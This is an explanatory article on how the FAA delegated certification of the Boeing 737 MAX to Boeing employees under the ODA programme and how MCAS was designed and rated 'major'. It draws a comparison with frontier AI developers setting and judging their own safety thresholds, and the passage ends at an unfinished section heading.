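# The Boeing 737 MAX, delegated aircraft certification and AI developers testing their own models

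## What aircraft certification decides, and what AI developers decide for themselves

The Boeing 737 MAX is a family of single-aisle jet airliners, the fourth generation of a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, first approved in 1967. The FAA approved the first MAX model in March 2017, after Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf had done much of the checking. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian carrier Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that on both flights wrong sensor readings had set off the Maneuvering Characteristics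 Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down in certain conditions. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) testing cite these 346 deaths because the companies that train the most capable AI models mostly test those models themselves, and decide themselves whether the results are good enough.

### Design, factory and aircraft

Before an airliner carries passengers, the FAA or someone acting for it must approve the design, the factory's system for reproducing it, and the individual aircraft, each with its own certificate.

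A type certificate is the approval of the design of an aircraft and all its component parts, according to the FAA's public guide *How it Works* (2026). Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, the head of the FAA issues one on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the agency's regulations and minimum standards. Each aircraft still needs a separate approval to fly, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*.

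A manufacturer that wants to sell a new version of an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that the applicant then evaluates the change and its effect on the aircraft, instead of certifying the whole design again. Boeing took this route for the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 1967 aircraft, and received an amended certificate on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). This route saves work on the parts that stay the same, but the applicant must still show that the new version meets the rules that apply to it.

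A production certificate allows a company to manufacture duplicates of an approved design. The FAA grants it after auditing the company's quality system. The holder may then obtain certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

Those last certificates are airworthiness certificates, one for each aircraft. According to the FAA (2026), they come at the end of production and confirm that an aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA let Boeing resume issuing them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. That decision gave Boeing back a role in checking finished aircraft but did not change who approves a design. The difference matters for the crashes because MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector who confirmed that a new 737 MAX matched its design would have confirmed that MCAS was on board.

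### Showing compliance and finding it

Approving an aircraft design consists largely of making compliance findings, which are formal judgements that a part of the design meets a particular rule. A large aircraft needs a great many of them.

According to the FAA, the agency first sets the certification basis, the rules the design must meet, including any special conditions for novel features. The manufacturer then writes certification plans listing the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance with each regulation. FAA staff assess whether those methods are technically sound. Findings of compliance are made during the test phase, first for individual details and then for the whole aircraft. The FAA holds a final board meeting and issues the type certificate only after all the findings are complete.

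The applicant *shows* that it complies with the requirements, and the FAA *finds* that it does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with applicable requirements* requires an applicant to show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has done so, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. The same duty applies to an amended type certificate. So the FAA starts from evidence that the manufacturer has produced, and would do so even if it had never delegated anything. The NTSB notes that manufacturers and their suppliers perform the safety assessments, which the FAA then reviews and accepts.

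Delegation lets a person or organisation designated by the FAA make a compliance finding that an FAA engineer would otherwise make. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which covered Boeing while it developed the 737 MAX, a unit of company employees performs certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA calls Boeing's unit an independent group within the company that represents the agency. In practice, one Boeing employee could prepare an analysis and another could find, on the FAA's behalf, that it met the rule. The FAA still issued the type certificate itself.

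A finding is also a fairly narrow judgment of whether a design meets a written rule, and a dangerous design can pass if the rule is incomplete or the evidence rests on a bad assumption. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, accepted this and concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was itself at fault. The inference is strong with respect to the rules, but it leaves open how much of the fault lay in them, how much in the evidence that Boeing supplied, and how much in who judged that evidence.

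### How dangerous a failure is, and how rare it must be

The central rule for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. It requires the manufacturer to identify the ways a system could fail, rate each failure by the severity of its effects, and show that it will be rare enough for its rating. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines four hazard classes and, below them, a category for failures that have no effect on safety and may happen at any rate.

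| Hazard class | Effect of the failure | Rate usually allowed, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference; no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significantly more work for the crew; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
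| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The rate is an average over a whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur in the working life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a fleet flies 100 million hours, a failure at the limit for "major" would occur about 1,000 times, and one at the limit for "hazardous" about ten times. A failure at the limit for "catastrophic" would have roughly a one in ten chance of occurring over the life of the fleet. Moving a failure up or down one class changes the permitted rate by a factor of a hundred.

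The figure of one in a billion has a specific and rather rough origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s British regulators were setting standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

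(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since because it considers the safety achieved with them in service acceptable. It treats the values as approximate because data on how often components fail are uncertain. For the two most severe classes, a calculated rate up to three times the limit may still count as meeting it. But even a calculated rate below one in a billion does not satisfy the agency if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can occur.

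A second requirement is that catastrophic failures, however small their calculated probability, must not result from a single failure. This requirement is now in the text of the regulation, as published in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and effective from 26 September 2024. Designers must assume that any one component or connection will fail on any given flight, however reliable it is, and must arrange the system so that the aircraft survives. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two sensors that could both fail from the loss of one power supply give less protection than they seem to. The FAA allows an exception where any experienced person would conclude that a failure would not happen, but applicants cannot use probabilities to argue for it.

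Both 2024 documents are newer than the 737 MAX. Boeing assessed the aircraft under the 1988 edition of the guidance, which already explained the fail-safe idea behind the single-failure rule. The FAA did not formally add the "hazardous" class until 2024, but the NTSB reports that Boeing's assessments used the same four class names.

The class assigned to a failure determines its permitted rate and affects how much analysis it needs. For a "major" failure, a comparison with similar equipment already in service, or a reasoned assessment without numbers, is often enough. "Hazardous" and "catastrophic" failures normally require a detailed safety analysis, and the ban on single failures applies only to the "catastrophic" class. Choosing the class takes judgement. The FAA describes this step as "necessarily qualitative", whereas estimating a failure's probability may involve numbers.

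Much of that judgement concerns pilots. The same fault may be a nuisance if the crew notices and corrects it within seconds, but can destroy the aircraft if they misread it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists are to judge whether a crew will recognise the problem and have time to act, with simulator or flight tests where the situation is complex. If the signs are recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the crew corrects the fault. The FAA also warns in its guidance that an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, and asks applicants to justify theirs. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond in time.

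### Self-testing by AI developers

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, follows a broadly similar process. It first writes a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. An example is the ability to give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Before the company releases a new model, its staff test for such abilities by setting the model tasks or having experts try to draw out harmful help. They then judge whether the results put the model over a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company publishes a report. Some developers also bring in outside evaluators, but the developers largely control the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found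 that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper calls the companies' part in this "checking their own homework". Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models and so have an interest in more outside assessment, but the paper's description of current practice does not depend on their proposals.

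AI developers decide more for themselves than Boeing did under ODA. Boeing unit members who made compliance findings applied FAA rules, using hazard classes defined in FAA guidance, and the aircraft could not enter service until the FAA had issued a certificate. A frontier AI developer sets the threshold, judges the result against it, and can revise the threshold later. In the United States, it can release a model without any equivalent of a type certificate.

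Aviation hazard classes are also based on what happens when a part fails, and each class determines the permitted failure rate, whereas AI capability thresholds are based on what a model can do when it works, often when used by someone who means harm. AI developers have no agreed equivalent to aviation's standard of one failure in a billion flight hours, and no long service record from which to derive one.

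## Before 2011: how Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The US government has used private individuals to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927, about thirty years before Congress created the FAA. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, began appointing designated engineering representatives, engineers who judged on its behalf whether a design met the rules. Some were consultants, and others worked for the manufacturer whose designs they judged. In the 1950s the agency first delegated authority to companies instead of named people, because the industry was growing quickly and the agency had few staff to spare. By 2005 the FAA was running four separate schemes for organisations and wanted to merge them, according to its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created ODA.

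Federal law has allowed the FAA to delegate certification work since 1958. Under the current provision, section 44702(d) of title 49 of the US Code, the head of the FAA may delegate to a "qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate, as well as the issuing itself. That person can be a company. The FAA may withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and unlike a certificate holder, the company cannot appeal to the NTSB. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004), the proposal that preceded the rule, describes people who perform a delegated function as legally distinct from their employer and acting independently of it, though the employer still pays them.

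### What the 2005 rule changed

The proposal came from a working group of industry and FAA members that the agency set up in 1993. When the FAA asked for comments, 36 organisations and individuals replied. Eleven broadly supported the proposal and 14, including two unions that represent FAA staff, opposed it. GAMA (2005), a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, called the final rule "a win-win situation".

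Before ODA, the FAA appointed each engineering representative individually, assigned an agency contact to oversee their work, and decided whether to renew the appointment. Under ODA, the FAA authorises the company instead. The company sets up a unit of at least two people, names an administrator to run it, writes a procedures manual for the FAA to approve, and picks the unit's members. It must also audit the unit and keep the records for five years for the FAA to review when it evaluates the unit. The FAA planned to carry out these evaluations every two years. It called this a systems approach and expected it to free staff who had been supervising individuals.

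| | Designated engineering representative | ODA unit member |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the person | The FAA | The company; the FAA can object |
| Who decides whether they continue | The FAA | The company |
| Who pays them | Their employer, or clients if they are a consultant | The company |
| Who oversees their work for the FAA | A contact at the FAA | Company managers and the unit's administrator; the FAA oversees the unit |
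| Whom they take a problem to | Their FAA contact | At Boeing, usually managers and advisers inside the company |

Boeing still paid the engineers who were already on its payroll. The main changes were in who chose them and how easily they could talk to the FAA.

Boeing, Piper Aircraft and an aerospace trade association objected that the draft rule still let the FAA review each proposed unit member, which they thought defeated the purpose of a systems approach. The FAA kept the review, but only until a company had shown that it could select qualified people, and expected that experienced companies might one day choose members without FAA review. It also said it did not consider unit members its own appointees. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019) reported that, in practice, Boeing chose the members and the FAA could veto its choices. Congress changed this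 arrangement after the crashes.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between the unit members and the FAA's technical experts, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching those experts. A 2019 review of the MAX certification by a panel of FAA, NASA and foreign aviation officials found that Boeing's procedures let unit members contact the FAA only on technical points, to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and that nothing specifically required them to pass on a safety concern.

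The FAA tried to protect unit members with a rule that requires the company to ensure nobody interferes with them, and it insisted that ODA "does not introduce any type of self-certification". But the FAA could enforce that rule only if it heard about interference, and Boeing's managers controlled much of what it heard. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* in 2019 that representatives in the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that "that check is no longer there". This is one person's recollection, but it fits the rule, since a unit member has no personal appointment for the FAA to take away.

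### Boeing's unit and the FAA office that oversaw it

AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported that Boeing would switch to ODA on 31 August 2009 after a period of training. That year the FAA created the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, based in Seattle, to supervise the unit. Three current and former employees told Kitroeff and colleagues that Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top official in Seattle, struggled to persuade engineers to join. One engineer who joined said he had gone "kicking and screaming".

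While Boeing was developing the MAX, the lead administrator of the unit that acted for the FAA was also a senior Boeing executive, the vice president for safety, security and compliance in the company's commercial aircraft division.

The available staffing figures date from after the crashes. The international panel counted 45 FAA employees in the oversight office in 2019, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The office oversaw about 1,500 unit members, more than 60 for each engineer. According to the panel, it had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, counted 42 employees in the office in 2020, including 23 engineers who did their own certification work as well as oversight.

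At the start of a project, the company notifies the FAA of its plans, and the FAA replies with the findings it will keep for itself. The FAA meant to delegate designs that were well understood, noncritical or low-risk, and to stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. Its choice depended heavily on the applicant's own account of the aircraft. After the crashes, the transportation secretary set up the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) confirmed that information Boeing supplied early on guided the FAA's decisions about which parts of the MAX needed its direct attention.

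The division of work could also change during a project. The FAA at first delegated 35 of the 93 certification plans for the MAX, and the share shifted over the next five years as the agency's confidence in the design and in Boeing changed. Such shifts were apparently normal. In 2015 Boeing complained that the FAA typically delegated very little at the start of a project, perhaps 30 percent, and then raised the share with little explanation. The complaint appears in the FAA's *ACMT* (2015), draft slides that consultants prepared for the agency's certification managers after interviewing manufacturers and FAA staff.

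### The arguments for and against delegation

The FAA justified ODA largely by pointing to its workload. Congressional auditors had reported in 1993 that certifying a new aircraft took five times as much work as in the late 1950s. The agency also had to monitor aircraft already in service and write new rules. If companies handled routine approvals, FAA engineers could concentrate on new technology and the work most critical to safety. Hiring more engineers was difficult because government salaries had fallen behind industry salaries. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own products best. The House Committee severely criticized how the FAA ran ODA, but it acknowledged that aviation authorities around the world delegate work to use that knowledge.

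Companies cared most about time. One manufacturer told the consultants that it had waited more than 200 days for the FAA to answer a project notification, then learned that the agency was keeping none of the findings for itself. Boeing said that more than half of the FAA's responses came later than agreed, and it expected its own submissions to grow by 15 percent a year while FAA staffing stayed flat. The delays are hard to measure. For one type of document, which settles how a rule applies to a design, the FAA's Boeing office recorded an average of 71 days and Boeing recorded 225. The FAA sometimes marked a document complete weeks or months before sending it to the company.

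Defenders also point to the safety record. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process noted that deaths on US airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019, and called the certification system a significant contributor. Better training, technology and procedures also contributed, and most airliners flying in those years had designs that the FAA approved before Boeing joined ODA. The record is therefore better evidence for delegation in general than for the 2005 version of it. The FAA also maintained, based on its long experience of managing delegated organisations, that their approvals were as good as its own.

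The main argument against delegation is the conflict of interest. A unit member who refuses to approve a design may delay a project their employer's income depends on, and that employer decides their pay and prospects. Critics also questioned the FAA's ability to supervise. One commenter on the draft rule warned that overseeing systems instead of individual findings would weaken technical oversight and eventually reduce safety. The FAA disagreed and predicted that safety would improve.

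Ten years later, the consultants found some support for the critic's view. Some FAA engineers were holding on to work because they feared becoming auditors and losing touch with technical detail. Yet the agency's job description for one group of engineers contained fewer than ten words about delegation and auditing. This weakens the argument that a shortage of engineers justifies delegation, because the agency still needs good engineers to check delegated work.

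Some FAA engineers also thought the agency's leaders were too close to the industry. Bahrami left the FAA in 2013 for the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents Boeing and other manufacturers, and urged Congress to allow "maximum use of delegation". In 2017 he returned to the FAA as its head of safety. A former FAA engineer told Kitroeff and colleagues that Bahrami wanted "abdication" rather than delegation. The FAA said he had dedicated his career to aviation safety.

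### Where the 96 percent figure comes from

Critics of ODA often say that Boeing certified 96 percent of its own work. The figure seems to come from a July 2019 *New York Times* article by Kitroeff and colleagues, who wrote that the FAA had reached that level of delegation to Boeing by 2018. They attributed the figure to an unnamed FAA official and did not explain what it was a percentage of.

The 96 percent probably counts pieces of certification work, as similar figures do. The Inspector General reported, from FAA data, that four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, the delegated share on large aircraft, measured in certification plans and the deliverables within them, has routinely exceeded 90 percent for several decades.

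A count like this can give a burn test on cabin material the same weight as the safety assessment of a flight-control system. Delegating 96 percent of the work might have been quite safe if the FAA had kept the most dangerous 4 percent and examined it well, but delegating much less could still have been unsafe if it included the assessment of one critical system. The figure is also for 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX, and doesn't show how much of the work on that aircraft was delegated.

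ODA clearly gave Boeing more authority over its own approvals, but it is also unclear how much it raised the delegated share. The consultants' slides put Boeing's share at 39 percent in about 2006 and 82 percent under ODA, counted by project. These figures are hard to reconcile with *Aviation Week*'s "several decades" above 90 percent unless the two measure different things. At HEICO, a parts maker, the share rose from 10 to 91 percent. But some manufacturers got more paperwork and no more freedom. Cessna's share fell from 68 to 55 percent, and its certification plans grew from an average of 236 pages to more than 5,000 in the few projects that the consultants compared.

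### Warnings before the FAA approved the MAX

In November 2011, when Boeing was starting work on the MAX, the Inspector General listed ODA among the department's main challenges for fiscal year 2012. The FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules under ODA, and some of its offices were not tracking or dealing with unit members who performed badly. The Inspector General also observed that ODA had significantly reduced the agency's role in approving the people who acted for it.

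In January 2013, lithium batteries on two of Boeing's new 787 airliners caught fire. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a titanium box that could contain a fire. The NTSB investigated the fire on a Japan Airlines 787 in Boston and concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing. The House Committee treats the fires as an early sign of weak oversight under ODA, although it accepts that ODA does not explain all of the 787's problems. The NTSB's finding supports that caution. Because the FAA's own review missed the gap, keeping more work inside the agency would not have been enough without better reviewing.

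In October 2015 the Inspector General reported that the FAA had no thorough method for deciding how many staff it needed to oversee ODA, and that its inspectors often found paperwork errors when they should have been looking for threats to critical systems. Manufacturers also complained about the attention to minor errors. One told the consultants that it had to do a full root-cause analysis over the use of sticky notes, as it would for a safety problem.

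By then the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over matters such as fuel tank flammability, millions of wrongly shaped fasteners, tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors who falsified records. In most of them, the FAA alleged that Boeing had failed to correct known problems, let them recur, or been slow to report them to the agency. Boeing and the FAA settled all 13 in December 2015. Boeing paid $12 million, faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms over the next five years, and promised to improve its safety management.

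According to the House Committee, the FAA's investigations had found Boeing employees representing the company's interests when their job was to represent the agency's. The settlement therefore stipulated that the people in the top two positions in Boeing's ODA "will not advocate" for Boeing. The FAA had evidence more than a year before it approved the MAX that the independence ODA depended on was failing at Boeing, and it accepted a written promise and a fine that was tiny compared with the company's profits. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2019 that Boeing had since missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties.

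Three unions representing FAA staff gave the last warning in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the MAX. They objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent and rely more on audits after approval. The unions had an interest in keeping the work with their members, but they also argued that an audit months or years after a finding was unlikely to catch an unsafe feature, and that by then many aircraft with that feature could already be carrying passengers.

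## 2011 to 2017: how MCAS was designed and its danger rated

Boeing developed MCAS to correct a side effect of the 737 MAX's new engines. In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the existing 737. The larger engines would not fit in the same place because the 737 was too low. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traces this problem to the aircraft's age. When Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s, passengers more often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand, so the aircraft sat close to the ground. The engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG, had 17 inches of ground clearance, compared with at least 29 inches on Boeing's 757. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher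 up.

### What the engines did to the controls

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point. Beyond that point, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, and the aircraft loses lift and stalls. Pilots normally have to push the nose down to recover.

A jet engine's casing, or nacelle, produces some lift when it meets the air at a steep angle. On the MAX, the new nacelles sat further ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so this lift tended to raise the nose. According to the NTSB, Boeing found in early tests and analysis that this happened at high angles of attack and medium speeds. The House Committee adds that engine thrust could push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high.

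The certification problem was how this felt to a pilot. Pilots raise the nose by pulling back on the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the rear of the tail. They should have to pull harder as they manoeuvre harder, so that they can feel how close they are to the limit. Test pilots check this in a wind-up turn, which they tighten progressively while the angle of attack rises. On the MAX, the column's resistance decreased during the manoeuvre, so a pilot who kept pulling with the same force could raise the nose further than intended and approach a stall.

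Investigators cite different rules that MCAS was meant to meet. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, names sections 25.143 and 25.255 of the federal aviation regulations in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash. Section 25.255 requires the force on the column to keep rising with the load on the aircraft, which is measured in multiples of gravity, or g. Section 25.143 forbids forces that build so slowly that a pilot may over-control. The House Committee cites section 25.203, on behaviour in stalls. In practice the rules required much the same of the MAX, that the column should not go light in the pilot's hands as the aircraft neared a stall. KNKT also says MCAS had the commercial purpose of making the MAX handle so much like the 737 NG that pilots could switch without simulator training.

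Boeing's engineers first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing that change the airflow, but these did not solve the problem. Boeing made some other aerodynamic changes and added MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, existing software that adjusted the tail automatically.

### How the software moved the tail

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail to which the elevators are attached. On a 737 the whole stabiliser pivots, and pilots use it to trim the aircraft, which means setting the tail so that the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. If a motor turns the stabiliser towards nose-down, the pilot must pull harder to keep the nose where it was. Without MCAS, the MAX lacked that extra pull in a wind-up turn.

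As Boeing delivered it, the system worked as follows.

1. **Inputs.** Each of the two flight control computers contained MCAS, but only one computer ran it on any flight. The left computer took the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. The computer in charge read the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side only. It also used the airspeed, the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), the flap position, how fast the nose was rising or falling, and whether the aircraft was in the air.
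2. **Trigger.** MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with Mach number.
3. **Movement.** It turned the stabiliser towards nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. KNKT gives 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second.
4. **Return.** When the measured angle fell below a second threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back to where it had started and reset itself.
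5. **Pilot trim.** Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Using them also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot had finished trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, from wherever it then stood.

The fifth step was based on the assumption that pilots who touched the switches would trim the aircraft completely. The repeat made some sense in a real wind-up turn, because a pilot still at a high angle of attack still needed the extra resistance. But if a sensor was stuck at a false high reading, the repeats would not stop on their own.

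The result depended on how much the pilots trimmed. Suppose that at low speed the stabiliser starts in line with the fuselage and can move 4.2 degrees nose-down before it reaches its stop. MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees, the maximum in the final design. The crew then trims back 1.5 degrees (an assumed figure) and releases the trim switches, leaving the stabiliser one degree nose-down from where it started. Five seconds later MCAS moves it to 3.5 degrees, and the crew trims it back to 2. The third activation moves it to the stop. The error would not have built up if the crew had cancelled each movement in full, and MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only once if they had not used the switches.

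On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut the power to any nose-down movement of the stabiliser, so a pilot's instinctive reaction stopped a runaway stabiliser. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active. Pilots could still cut power to the trim motor with two switches between the seats, then turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker also has a system called MCAS, but pilots can override that version by moving the column.

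### The version Boeing assessed in 2012 and the version it delivered

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It was designed for hard manoeuvres that airline passengers almost never experience, such as the high-speed wind-up turn, so it activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high. Intentionally or not, the g-force condition also protected against a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, because an aircraft in an ordinary climb would not have pulled enough g for a false reading to activate MCAS.

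Flight tests then showed poor handling near the stall at low speeds with the flaps up. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover this as well. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed in nearly level flight, at about the normal 1 g, so Boeing removed the requirement for high g before MCAS could activate. It also let MCAS move the stabiliser further, because the same small movement produces less force at low speed, roughly a quarter as much at half the speed.

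| | First version, assessed in 2012 | Revised version, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | High-speed wind-up turns | The same, plus approaches to a stall at low speed |
| Conditions on the aircraft's motion | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest movement at high Mach number | 0.6 degrees | 0.65 degrees |
| Largest movement at low Mach number | Not designed for this range | 2.5 degrees |
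| Time to reach the largest movement, at 0.27 degrees a second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds at low Mach number |
| Share of the 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel | 14 percent | 60 percent at low Mach number |

The often-quoted rise from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees is thus correct only for low speed. At high speed the limit hardly changed. The time in the table is calculated from KNKT's figure for the rate, and it agrees well with the flight recorder data from the crashes, where the first movements lasted 10 and 9 seconds.

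The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that examined the certification after the crashes, said MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". JATR (2019) asked in particular about the dangers of designing software for one scenario and then modifying it for another. Removing the g-force condition probably mattered as much as enlarging the movement, because the false readings on the two accident flights would have been unlikely to trigger MCAS if the condition had remained. After the change, one bad sensor was enough to trigger it on any flight once the pilots had retracted the flaps and were flying by hand.

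The design also conflicted with Boeing's own requirements. MCAS was not to have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" or interfere with recovery from a dive. The House Committee found that it did both on the accident flights.

### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Boeing's engineers first rated the danger of an MCAS malfunction in late 2012. They used a functional hazard assessment, which examines what would happen if a function failed or acted when it should not, and assigns each outcome a hazard class. Engineers do this before the design is settled.

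The assessment covered several failures, including two in which MCAS moved the stabiliser when nothing called for it. In one, MCAS ran to its limit, which was then 0.6 degrees. In the other, the stabiliser ran for three seconds, a standard case from section 25.255. Boeing also considered movement that continued until the pilot reacted, and gave it the same rating as the three-second case. Pilots flew two situations in a full-motion simulator, a failure in a wind-up turn and one in level flight.

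Boeing rated both failures "major" in the normal range of flight, which includes a routine climb after take-off. KNKT reports a rating of "hazardous" for the wider range that includes hard manoeuvres. This probably explains why some accounts of the MAX say Boeing rated MCAS "hazardous" and others say "major".

The case for "major" was that pilots could easily deal with the failure. Boeing told investigators that its assessment relied on four assumptions about them:

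- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

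Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they agreed with FAA guidance. In its guidance on flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce high forces on the controls, and it therefore treated those forces as brief. Under the regulations, a pilot may have to pull with up to 75 pounds of force for a short time using both hands, but with no more than 10 pounds for a long time.

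It is not entirely clear how quickly pilots were expected to respond, although the usual figure is four seconds. KNKT says Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. It also describes separate FAA guidance on autopilots and similar systems, under which pilots normally take at least one second to recognize a failure and testers should then wait at least three more before starting a recovery in the climb or cruise. These add up to four seconds, but they are minimum delays for a test, meant to keep a test pilot who expects the failure from reacting unrealistically fast. They do not show that an airline crew will diagnose an unfamiliar failure in that time.

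The assumption also treated pulling back on the column and trimming away the force as a single reaction. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, well within the expected time. He did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for 10 seconds. KNKT considered this understandable, since the crew was reacting to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS, which they did not know about. Boeing had correctly predicted the first reaction but wrongly expected crews to then reliably trim away the force. After repeated MCAS activations, the recorder showed a pull of 103 pounds on the column, and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

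### The 2012 simulator result

Boeing had early evidence of how much reaction time mattered. On 1 November 2012 one of its engineers wrote to two test pilots about the MCAS hazard assessment. In a simulator session, a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had found the result "catastrophic". According to Boeing's record, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its maximum safe speed. The House Committee found that Boeing never told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about this result.

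Boeing recorded the session as a "slow reaction time scenario", which leaves open whether the pilot was slow or delayed on purpose. If the delay was deliberate, the result does not show that typical pilots would take so long. Either way, it shows Boeing knew that the same failure could be "major" or "catastrophic" depending on when the pilot acted. A "major" failure is allowed to occur ten thousand times as often as a "catastrophic" one, so a difference of several seconds in the assumed reaction time could greatly change how reliable the system had to be.

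If a pilot took 10 seconds to react and the stabiliser kept moving until then, it would have travelled about 2.7 degrees at KNKT's rate. The first version of MCAS had a 0.6-degree limit, which would have stopped the stabiliser after about two seconds, before a pilot was expected to respond. The version revised in 2016 could run for nine seconds and reach 2.5 degrees. The comparison is inexact because a given angle has less effect at low speed, but the revision clearly made a late response more dangerous within the low-speed range, so Boeing had good reason to test slow reactions again.

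### What Boeing reassessed in 2016, and what it did not test

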